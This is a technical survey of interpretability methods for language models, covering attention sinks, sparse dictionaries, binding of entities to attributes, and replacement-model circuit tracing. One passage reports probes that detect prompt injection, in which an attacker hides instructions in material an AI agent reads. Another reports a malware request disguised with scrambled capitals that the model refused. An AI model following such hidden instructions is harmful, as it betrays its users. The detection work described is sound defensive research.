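In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, and over many layers this could make the positions too similar. A head that attends mainly to the first token leaves the position it is updating almost unchanged. This account seems compatible with the previous one, because switching off heads in individual layers reduces mixing over many layers.

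A model seems to benefit from having some way to switch heads off, and a sink seems to be one of several that work. One could also see the sink as a by-product of softmax that a different design would make unnecessary. Gated attention, for example, gives the model a separate way to turn down a head's output, and Peng and colleagues describe it as filling the same role as the sink. They also trained models from scratch with two changes that make the sink form earlier. Both versions did better than a standard transformer and about as well as gated attention.

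### When a head does nothing

If this is right, an inactive head attends to a position on which no dictionary was trained. Suppose a head attends to any earlier instruction that restricts the model's output and copies it to the position where the model is writing its answer. From that position, the head's attention score for BOS is 5.

In one text, none of the 20 other positions contains such an instruction, and each has a score of 0. BOS then gets $e^5/(e^5+20)$, or 88%, of the attention, and the head writes almost nothing. In another text, one of the 20 positions contains such an instruction and has a score of 8, so it gets 95% of the attention and BOS gets 5%. The query and the BOS vector are the same in both texts, so latents at the query position and at BOS couldn't show whether the head was active.

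An attention-output dictionary would show the difference only indirectly. A latent for the instruction might be active in the second text. It would be inactive in the first, but a poor reconstruction of the head's output could also leave it inactive. A reviewer would have to look at the attention pattern to know that the head had attended to BOS. They would need the scores for BOS and all the other positions to know why, because softmax computes each attention weight from all the scores.

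Circuit tools mostly leave out why a head attends to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. *circuit-tracer*, a software library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), builds attribution graphs from transcoders, including the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. It holds the attention patterns fixed, as Anthropic's earlier graphs did. If a head attends almost entirely to BOS, its connections from other tokens are very weak, and the graph doesn't show what would have made them stronger.

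Hanna and colleagues also leave BOS out of one of their interventions. They gave Gemma 2 2B a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan and set the latents for Spanish to −2 times their original values "at all non-BOS positions". The model continued in English. Excluding BOS is a reasonable precaution if latent activations there are unreliable, as at least one measurement indicates.

### Running a dictionary on BOS

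A user can apply a dictionary to BOS. Wu (2024), in *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, ran a 16K residual-stream dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B on the question "Would you be able to travel through time using a wormhole?" Between 47 and 93 latents had an activation above 1 on each of the 13 ordinary tokens, compared with 7,017 on BOS, or about 43% of the dictionary. The numbers match those in the official Gemma Scope tutorial.

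This count comes from one prompt and one dictionary, but another prompt should give the same count at BOS, because later tokens can't affect it. The vector's length probably explains most of the result. When a vector is very long, a latent's bias and threshold hardly matter, so almost every latent whose encoder direction has a positive dot product with the vector will fire. If the vector's direction were unrelated to the dictionary, about half of the latents would fire.

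A description with 7,017 active latents is useless to a reader, and including it can distort other results. The average number of latents with activations above 1 is 72 per token for the 13 ordinary tokens, but 568 with BOS included. BOS could also top the list of most-activating examples for thousands of unrelated latents. Masking BOS is sensible for most purposes, as long as users remember that the dictionary has no usable description of that position.

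### Whether a constant vector needs a dictionary

BOS arguably doesn't need a description, because it carries no information about the prompt. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that other tokens never update the first token through attention. If that token is always BOS, its vector at each layer is the same for every text, so one could record it once per layer and look it up. A dictionary trained on it would receive the same vector billions of times and could learn only that this is the BOS vector.

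The reply is correct about the vector, and it even makes one part of attention easier to describe. A head's key at BOS, $k_0$, is also constant, apart from the rotation that depends on distance. Leaving aside rotation and normalisation, each latent $m$ at the query position adds

$$f_m(x_i)\,t_m, \qquad t_m = \frac{d_m^\top W_Q^\top k_0}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

to the score for BOS. For a 16K dictionary, that is a list of 16,384 numbers per head, compared with 268 million pair weights in the full table. Since one can record $k_0$ exactly, there is no error term on the key side. Such a list would show which latents tend to switch a head off, and anyone with a published suite and the model's weights could compute it.

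But the amount of attention BOS receives varies with the prompt, as in the instruction example, so a constant vector can have a variable effect. The list of $t_m$ accounts for the query's effect on this attention but leaves out competition from other positions. The missing dictionary is easy to replace, but the general problem of explaining attention remains.

#### Sinks and special tokens elsewhere

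The reply applies only when every text starts with the same token. Some models, including Qwen and Pythia, don't put BOS at the start of a text, so the first vector initially depends on the first word. Peng and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, this vector comes to point in nearly the same direction in every text within two blocks. If the same happens in Qwen, the vectors that the Qwen-Scope team filtered out for their extreme norms probably varied little in the later layers, but they may have varied more in the first few.

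Sinks can also form in the middle of a text, for example on punctuation. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that the vectors for such tokens in a Llama-based speech model point in nearly the same direction as the BOS vector. Rotating two of these vectors towards the nearest ordinary token removed both the sinks and the massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token's vector towards BOS created a new sink. This is good evidence that the vector's direction causes the sink, at least in this model.

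In vision-language models, massive activations also occur on some image tokens. *Mind the Spike* (2026) found that blocking the affected image token from attending to the text token with massive activations suppressed the image token's own massive activation on 75% to 100% of images. Whether a later token becomes a sink can therefore depend on its attention to an earlier one.

Unlike BOS, these later sinks vary with the input, because their position depends on it and they can attend to earlier tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis that found that sinks in vision-language models contain structured, global information that affects the output. This could be information about the prompt if the sink comes later in the text, but not if it is a BOS token in first position. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope excluded tokens by type, not by norm, so their training data probably included some mid-text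 sinks. How well the dictionaries describe these sinks is an open question, because a few rare tokens have little effect on an average score.

The other excluded tokens also differ from BOS. An EOS token can attend to the whole document before it, so its vector varies with the document. This probably matters little in ordinary use, because generation stops at EOS, and the model predicts EOS at the previous token, where the dictionaries apply.

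The user prefix in chats is a more serious exception. At the start of a conversation, it follows only BOS, so its vectors are the same every time. In the second turn, the same tokens follow the user's first message and the model's reply, and their vectors can contain information about both. Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat-model dictionaries on single documents with one user prefix at the start, and skipped the activations there. The dictionaries were therefore never trained on a user prefix in the middle of a conversation, where its vectors can vary.

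## Features that span several tokens, heads or layers

Even a dictionary trained on every position, special tokens included, would take in only one position's vector at a time. The training activations also arrive in shuffled order, so the vectors for two neighbouring words are no more connected in training than vectors from two different documents. This would be harmless if the fourth premise were true and each feature belonged to one position, one head and one layer. Four kinds of case test that premise:

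- Context stored at one position. The full stop after a paragraph about pets can carry the information that the text is about pets.
- A relation between two positions. In "a green square and a blue circle", "green" goes with "square" and not with "circle".
- An attention feature spread over several heads, each of which moves part of the same signal.
- A feature that several layers build up, each adding part of it.

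### Context stored at one position

After the first attention layer, a token's vector contains information about earlier tokens, and an ordinary dictionary can have latents for that information. For example, Kissane and colleagues found latents for questions and for pets.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how long such information lasts in the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. After a latent in a standard SAE activated, the residual stream vectors at later positions stayed unusually well aligned with its direction. The alignment faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in texts made by joining sentences from different documents, so it depends on the whole document, not just on neighbouring words.

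Standard dictionaries tend to favour properties of the current token. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Gemma Scope latent for "The" at the start of a sentence.

A dictionary may also list the same piece of context more than once. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine an attention layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token's own:

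$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}.$$

If $v$ is the model's direction for toxic content, the layer creates another direction, $Av$, that represents toxicity in the previous token. A dictionary would probably learn both, but its list of latents wouldn't show that they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features and stress that their arguments are conjectural. If they are right, a reviewer who suppressed one toxicity latent could leave its echo in place.

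### Which attribute goes with which entity

A sum of feature directions can't by itself express a relation. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is sitting on the other. A model that answers questions about who owns what must therefore do more than add feature directions. Researchers call the difficulty of representing such relations the binding problem.

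Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds an abstract tag, a binding ID, to each name and the same ID to the matching country:

$$\begin{aligned}
z_{\text{Alice}} &= f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), & z_{\text{France}} &= f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0),\\
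z_{\text{Bob}} &= f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1), & z_{\text{Thailand}} &= f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $f_E$ and $f_A$ give the content of the entity (the name) and the attribute (the country), and $b_E$ and $b_A$ give the ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose ID matches his.

#### Interventions on binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mostly on LLaMA-30B. When they replaced the activations at one country with those from another text, the model linked the new country to the same name. Changing the position encodings to swap the two names' positions barely changed the answers, and doing the same for the countries had only a small effect, so the model evidently wasn't matching names to countries by position.

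They then changed only the tags. They estimated the difference between the two country tags by averaging activations over 500 samples, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. They did the same for the names.

| Intervention | Accuracy on the original pairing | With random vectors of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | – |
| Swap the country tags | 0–3% | 98–100% |
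| Swap the name tags | 0–1% | 98–100% |
| Swap both | 97–99% | 97–100% |

Swapping either set of tags reversed the pairing, and swapping both restored it. This is strong causal evidence because the swaps changed which country the model paired with each person without changing any name or country.

The tags also work across tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt removed them from texts with three name-country pairs, accuracy fell to about chance (33%). Putting in tags estimated on a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, and tags from a task about fruits raised it to 80%. The interventions worked better in larger models. Models don't always use binding IDs, though. In one question-answering task, the model used a mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

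*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) argues that the important variable is the order in which entities and attributes appear. It finds a subspace that mainly encodes this order and affects how the model binds attributes to entities. In texts with one attribute per entity, such as the one about Alice and Bob, order and binding ID can't be told apart.

#### Whether a dictionary could recover the relation

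Wattenberg and Viégas suspect that dictionaries could be unable to learn binding IDs. The IDs only need to differ from one another within a text, so they might be effectively random across texts, leaving no regularity to learn. This concern seems overstated for the name-country task. Random IDs would tend to cancel out when averaged over hundreds of texts, yet the averaged vectors reversed the pairing almost perfectly. A dictionary could therefore plausibly learn latents for "first in the list" and "second in the list".

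A dictionary might still divide the ID vectors arbitrarily. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt found that many linear combinations of the ID vectors also worked as IDs, as long as the two in use were far enough apart. The IDs therefore seem to occupy a continuous region, and dictionaries trained with different random seeds tend to divide such regions differently.

Even if the latents were perfect, the list would show "Alice" and the tag "first" at one position, and "France" and the tag "first" at another. A reader who knew what the tags meant could match Alice with France by comparing positions, but no single entry would contain that pairing. If the tags ended up in the error term, the list would be the same for a text in which Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France.

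Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads do the comparison. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also finds binding subspaces in the space of queries and keys.

No one seems to have directly tested whether SAE latents recover binding IDs. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who found paired latents that act as slots for the current topic. They suggest that such directions could play a similar role to binding mechanisms, but say that their findings don't prove it.

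A direct test would be fairly easy to run. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an intervention that subtracts the mean vector for one ID at the query position and adds the mean vector for the other, with the vectors estimated on half of the entities and tested on the rest. One could repeat the intervention using only the part of the difference between the two vectors that an SAE reconstructs. If the answer still switched to the other entity's attribute, the SAE's latents would contain the ID.

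### Dictionaries that use the order of tokens

Since late 2025, several groups have tried to build token order into the dictionary itself. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the theoretical case for this. An SAE's loss is a sum of separate terms, one per token. Interpreted probabilistically, it assumes that the latents at different positions are independent and that every position needs about the same number of them. But in the two models studied, the activations took up more dimensions as a text went on, and the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at a position.

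Because of the mismatch, training doesn't specifically favor latents that stay active over a whole passage. An ordinary latent can still do so, since each vector already includes context.

#### Encouraging neighbouring tokens to agree

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE sets aside 20% of its latents as high-level ones and trains them to be similar on adjacent tokens. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level activations at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ texts, the extra loss is

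$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\,s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}},$$

plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. It is low when a token's high-level latents resemble those of the token before it more than those from other texts. The comparison with other texts keeps the dictionary from making these latents constant.

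Bhalla and colleagues compared the Temporal SAE with two standard designs. BatchTopK SAEs are TopK SAEs that limit the average number of active latents per token over a batch, and Matryoshka SAEs contain a smaller dictionary that must reconstruct the activations by itself. On Gemma 2 2B, all three explained 75% or 76% of the variance and had the same interpretability score. Probes on the Temporal SAE were much better at identifying an exam question's subject and which question a token came from, and little or no worse at identifying parts of speech.

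The latents a researcher finds depend partly on how far apart the compared tokens are. In Pythia-160M, comparing a token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised probe accuracy on context by 11 points and lowered it on syntax by 10.

A Temporal SAE uses token order only during training. Its encoder still takes one vector at a time, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) objects that the SAE learns to reproduce individual token states. Focusing on adjacent tokens may also miss some concepts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) observes that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions, and trains its dictionaries on the average vector of a whole span instead.

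#### Predicting a token's vector from earlier ones

Lubana and colleagues' method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a new part. An attention operation inside the dictionary produces the predicted part, and a standard sparse code describes the new part. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed vectors about as well as a BatchTopK SAE, with lower normalised error on stories (0.139 against 0.152), equal error on web text and slightly higher error on code.

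The predicted and standard SAE codes differed more in how they reflected the structure of a text. In 50 stories written by GPT-5 with clear event boundaries, the predicted codes were much more similar for tokens within the same event than for tokens from different events. Standard SAE codes generally showed little similarity between tokens. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, grouping tokens by their standard SAE codes matched the misleading reading, while grouping them by their predicted codes matched the correct one.

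These tests measure which tokens have similar codes. They don't show that standard SAEs lost the information, which could be present in latents that contribute little to overall similarity. The predicted part accounts for about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length, but its code isn't sparse. Understanding it would require knowing why the dictionary's own attention operation attends where it does.

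#### Giving each latent a memory

Luo and colleagues let each latent carry over its own past. In their Persistent SAE, latent $j$ has a state $h_j$ that mixes its previous value with its new activation $a_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}.$$

The dictionary learns $\lambda_j$ during training and reconstructs the vector from the states. With $\lambda_j = 0.5$, less than 0.1% of a state remains after ten tokens. With $\lambda_j = 0.99$, 90% remains after ten tokens and 37% after a hundred. Most latents were fast, and a few were slow.

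Luo and colleagues also trained the other designs for comparison, each with 16,384 latents:

| Dictionary | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B | Interpretability score, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 94% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka | 92% | 72% | 0.89 |
| Temporal | 93% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Persistent | 93% | 73% | 0.85 |

In this comparison, using token order changed what the latents represented but didn't improve reconstruction. The slowest 1% of latents scored 0.79 for interpretability, compared with 0.89 for the faster half. However, the slowest latents were nearly as good for identifying a text's current subject as latents chosen using subject labels.

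The slow latents also did well in a test on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues ran records of failed attacks through Gemma 2 2B, trained a probe at the end of the untrusted material, and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Standard SAE latents were among the best at detecting the attack at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slow latents kept a clearer signal.

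Some of this advantage comes from the dictionary's own memory. A slow state can preserve a signal after the model has stopped representing it, so the state isn't necessarily a feature of the model at that position. Luo and colleagues found that adding these directions to the model's activations changed whether it reported an injection, which is partial evidence that the model uses them. They tested this in a separate monitoring model, not in the agent that had read the attack.

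#### What these dictionaries do for binding

Most of these designs are better suited to topics than to relations. A Persistent SAE's latent carries forward only its own activation, so it can't record that Alice goes with France. Averaging over a span is worse still. In Feng and Steinhardt's additive model, the four vectors add up to

$$f_E(\text{Alice}) + f_E(\text{Bob}) + f_A(\text{France}) + f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_E(0) + b_E(1) + b_A(0) + b_A(1),$$

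and exchanging the countries leaves this sum unchanged. A dictionary that received only their average couldn't distinguish the two pairings, however many latents it had. Temporal Feature Analysis could in principle link a country to its name through its attention operation, but Lubana and colleagues' tests on stories and ambiguous sentences don't show whether it does.

### Features spread over several heads

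Attention heads may share features as neurons do, with several heads jointly carrying one feature and each head taking part in many. Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this phenomenon, called attention superposition, with multi-token transcoders. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might present at a lab meeting.

A multi-token transcoder takes in the residual stream over a whole text and predicts either the attention output or the residual stream after the layer. It has three steps. An encoder computes feature activations at every source position, as in an SAE. Each feature then moves to other positions through its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Finally, a decoder adds the feature's direction at the destination. Leaving out the bias, the prediction at position $i$ is

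$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_m d_m \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \ell_{m0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h \ell_{mh}\, a^h_{ij} \Big) f_m(x_j).$$

The learned number $\ell_{mh}$ determines how much feature $m$ uses head $h$, and it can be negative. The term with $\delta_{ij}$, which is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, lets a feature act within a single token position. A feature can therefore describe attention, an MLP-like computation or a combination of the two.

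Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another tracked sentiment about to be negated, with a positive value before the reversal and a negative one after it. Features for induction mostly used known induction heads, and features with similar mixtures of heads often had related functions, such as predicting delimiters.

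Another common type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. If a property has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 on successive tokens, such a feature writes 0, 0, 1, 0, −1, marking where the property starts and stops. The team isn't sure what these features do, but suggests they might be like edge detectors in vision. An ordinary dictionary could still describe the result, since the feature writes the difference to one position, but it would need two latents, one for each sign.

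#### Tying each feature to one head

To test for superposition, the team trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse, and they attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often.

This result is expected if features are spread over heads. A feature that uses three heads equally would need three single-head copies, which triples its share of L0. But the restricted version also has less freedom to, for instance, subtract one attention pattern from another, so it needs extra features for the "current minus previous" pattern even if the model doesn't treat that pattern as a unit. The team describes the result as a moderate update towards attention superposition, which seems about right.

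A single latent in the published suites' attention dictionaries can cover contributions from several heads in a layer, so this problem affects the suites less than the premise implies.

#### Where a head attends and what it moves

Jermyn and colleagues also asked whether the information that attention heads move is coupled to where they move it. If the two were independent, one could learn features with an ordinary SAE and then work out how the heads move them.

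The team first ran SAE features through whichever single head moved them most in a given text. The multi-token features looked slightly cleaner. Using only one head put the SAE features at a disadvantage, but choosing the best head for each text helped them.

They then trained a dictionary whose encoder learned only to reconstruct activations, with a separate decoder that moved each feature through one head. These features were much harder to interpret than those of a single-head transcoder trained for attention from the start. They often attended very broadly or responded to several unrelated things. Reconstruction with this setup was somewhat better than the transcoder's when very few features were active and error was high, but otherwise similar or substantially worse. The team concluded that the features and how attention moves them are probably coupled.

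If so, the latents in a residual-stream dictionary may not be the units that attention moves, even when they describe each position well. There is also no obviously correct number of those units. When the team grouped features by their mixtures of heads, the group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no clear division between narrow skip-gram rules and broad copying. One copying operation that moves many dimensions of content can therefore appear as many separate features.

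### Features spread over several layers

Suppose the MLPs at layers 3, 5 and 8 each contribute a third of a feature's magnitude along the same direction. A residual-stream dictionary at layer 9 receives the whole feature and can have a latent for it. Each MLP-output dictionary receives only a third, which may be too weak to activate a latent. Nothing in the suite records that the three layers contributed to the same feature.

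Jermyn and colleagues looked for such sharing in attention by training SAEs on value vectors, which contain what a head copies from a position. They used layers 4 and 10 of their 18-layer model, which had the clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of all the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both sets joined. At the same normalised error, the joint SAE used about half as many active latents as the other two combined. At the same L0, its error was about 0.3 lower.

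The size of the gain depends on how one combines the errors of the two separate SAEs. The team added the errors and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If both errors are 0.40, this gives 0.57, while a plain average gives 0.40. Unless the normalisation makes up for the difference, this rule exaggerates the benefit of the joint SAE.

We would also expect a joint dictionary to need half as many latents as two separate dictionaries if the two layers had the same content. If each layer needs 30 latents and all 30 are shared, a joint dictionary needs 30 instead of 60. Directions persist in the residual stream, so value vectors at the two layers could share content without the layers jointly computing anything. The result is good evidence that separate dictionaries describe some things twice, but weaker evidence for features that neither layer contains alone.

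Crosscoders can remove this duplication because one latent can represent a feature that persists through several layers. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the joint contribution of several MLPs. In the example with layers 3, 5 and 8, one latent could represent the contributions of all three if the input at layer 3 already determines what the later layers add. Gemma Scope 2 includes only a limited set of crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders.

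Neither design recovers relations between tokens, because both work on one token at a time. Anthropic's circuit diagrams built from cross-layer transcoders alone add together every route through the attention heads. Jermyn and colleagues added attention-output latents, which let them locate the attention steps. A version with latents shared across layers reconstructed the outputs better at a given sparsity and made the diagrams somewhat simpler. It had to compute some of its latents from the attention outputs, because the residual stream at a single position doesn't fully determine what attention will bring in.

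### Whether every relation is written to one position

The model computes its next-token prediction from the final residual vector at a single position. Any relation that affects the prediction must therefore affect a single vector, and one could argue that a dictionary at every layer must capture it there. There is evidence that relations often affect a single vector early. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), models bind a group of entities by collecting information about all of them at the last entity's token, from which attention can later retrieve one entity given another.

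If that vector describes only one group, an ordinary dictionary may be enough. A reader could infer that "Bob" and "Thailand" belong together because their latents are active at the same position, so the pair would not need its own latent.

This fails when a vector describes several groups. If "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand" are all active at the same position, the list again doesn't show who lives where. The dictionary would need either separate latents for each role in the relation, like echo features, or a latent for each combination. With 1,000 names and 200 countries there are 200,000 combinations, more than the 131K latents in the widest layer-complete dictionaries for Gemma 2. Most combinations would also be too rare in the training text to be worth a latent.

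The final position may also receive only the outcome. When the model answers "Bangkok", a latent for Bangkok can be active there, but the model selected that answer by comparing binding IDs in an attention score. The model doesn't need to write "Bob lives in Thailand" into any one vector before somebody asks about Bob. It can keep the relation as matching binding IDs at two positions. A reviewer who wanted to know what the model could report about Bob would then have to compare positions, even with perfect latents at each of them.

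Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for relations directly, by training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors. They cite earlier work on BERT, an older language model, which found that after a fixed linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the distance between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. None of the layer-complete suites includes such a dictionary.

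## Whether the dictionaries together reproduce the model

The fifth premise behind a feature inventory is that the dictionaries together reproduce the model. One can test this by running the model with their reconstructions in place of its own activations. Most published scores come from doing this at one site at a time, and replacing many activations at once has changed the model's predictions considerably.

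### One dictionary at a time

The delta loss of 0.162 that He and colleagues report for their 128K residual-stream dictionary at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B is the increase in loss from dropping that one dictionary's error term. It doesn't include the errors at the other 95 layer-site pairs in the model.

The effect of splicing in a dictionary also depends on the site, because a sublayer contributes only part of the residual vector. Suppose an MLP's output has a tenth of the squared length of the residual vector after that layer, and that a dictionary at either site leaves an error with 20% of its target's squared length. The residual-stream dictionary then changes the residual vector by 20% of its squared length, while the MLP dictionary changes it by only 2%.

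It is tempting to estimate the cost of using all the dictionaries by adding up their separate losses. If each of Llama's 32 residual-stream dictionaries cost 0.162, the total would be about 5.2, and the average probability of the correct next token would fall by a factor of about 180. But this estimate could be far off in either direction. For small errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ at two sites, the joint loss is roughly

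$$\Delta L(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2) \approx \Delta L(\varepsilon_1) + \Delta L(\varepsilon_2) + \varepsilon_1^\top H\, \varepsilon_2,$$

where $H$ contains the mixed second derivatives of the loss. The last term can be negative if both dictionaries drop the same direction, because the second splice then removes something that is already gone. It can be positive if the model keeps the same information in two places and can use either, because losing one copy does no harm but losing both does.

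The formula also treats $\varepsilon_2$ as fixed, but it may change in a joint run, because the later dictionary receives a vector that the earlier one has already altered. That vector may be unlike anything in the later dictionary's training data. Measuring the combined error therefore requires running the dictionaries together.

### Replacing every MLP

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then built a replacement model in which the transcoder's predictions replace the output of every MLP. The attention layers are unchanged and compute new patterns from the altered residual stream.

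The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, or nearly 600,000 per layer, more than twice the width of the widest layer-complete transcoders in Gemma Scope 2. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 latents active on an average token. The replacement model, which differed from the original only in its MLP outputs, matched the original's most likely next token on just 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were limited to those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

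Matching improved with scale, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones, which make up most of the transcoders in the published suites. The largest transcoder for Haiku, with 30 million latents, still had an error of 21.7%.

Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how closely a replacement's predictions match the original model's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* built a simpler replacement by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, this replacement at first had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, which is worse than always returning the mean. After a linear map was trained to correct the pruned output, the replacement's predictions were closer to the original's than the transcoders' were, although its FVU was still much higher. Adding further terms lowered the FVU without improving the predictions, so some of what transcoders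 reconstruct seems irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

The same work compared transcoder latents with individual neurons. Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, latents that closely match one neuron account for roughly half of all latent activity in late layers. In the tests on Gemma 3 4B, these were the latents that recurred across random seeds and followed the MLP's response to small changes in its input. The others mostly did neither, but they had some use in detecting phrases. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired on the phrase in its strongest example, while single neurons almost never did. A transcoder can therefore contain many readable latents that don't correspond to stable parts of the MLP.

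### Making the copy exact on one prompt

Because the replacement model often gives a different answer, Ameisen and colleagues don't use it directly to study individual prompts. They build a local replacement model, which fits one prompt exactly. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the error of every MLP reconstruction. The local model reuses the recorded patterns and factors, and adds each error back:

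$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell},$$

where $y^\ell$ is the original MLP output at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the transcoder's prediction. All its activations and outputs now match the original's.

This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also match, because the error terms would then contain the entire MLP output. The construction is still useful because, with attention and normalisation fixed, it expresses each latent's input as a sum of linear contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error nodes. Each error node represents the error at one layer and position. It contributes to later nodes but has no inputs, so an explanation can't be traced back past it.

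#### How much passes through error nodes

Two scores measure how much of a graph the latents explain. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strength of every edge and scale the edges into each node to sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through latents alone. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources other than error nodes.

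For one example prompt, the team gives these figures:

| Dictionary, 10 million latents in total | Completeness | Replacement | Influence starting at error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The two kinds of transcoder have almost the same completeness but different replacement scores, probably mostly because their paths differ in length. If a fraction $c$ of each node's input comes from outside the error nodes, about $c^{\ell}$ of the influence along a path of $\ell$ steps avoids them. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Using the completeness scores for $c$ gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the replacement scores. The fit is partly luck, since the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.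 Still, it shows how modest errors at each step can add up to a large gap in the whole explanation.

Progress since then seems gradual. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed number of active latents among a model's layers. Compared with giving every layer the same number, the method raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 in a test on 100 prompts with 360 active latents per token.

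Errors can also be concentrated where they most harm an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals and letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had activated the latents for refusal. The prompt was unlike typical text, which probably made reconstruction worse, but safety reviewers are likely to care about such prompts.

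#### What one exact run leaves open

Freezing the attention patterns also hides some causes. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect was to change where the model attended. The experiments they used to check the graph couldn't detect such an effect because they also held attention fixed.

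The graph also leaves out latents that stayed inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that turn off when the prompt names a familiar person or contains a question the model can answer. Explaining why Haiku makes up an answer requires knowing what turned them off, which the graph doesn't show.

Even for the part of the computation a graph covers, the local model may produce the right numbers in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, where larger dictionaries did worse. The team suspects that the frozen normalisation factors cause the errors in size. However, the influence of one latent on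 another in the graph predicted fairly well the effect of removing the first from the original model (a rank correlation of 0.72).

Cross-layer transcoders can leave out steps in the model's computation because one latent can contribute to many later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph collapses into latents in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it can't show the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another, as they do in the per-layer graph. If the original model also has this reinforcement, the shorter explanation is wrong.

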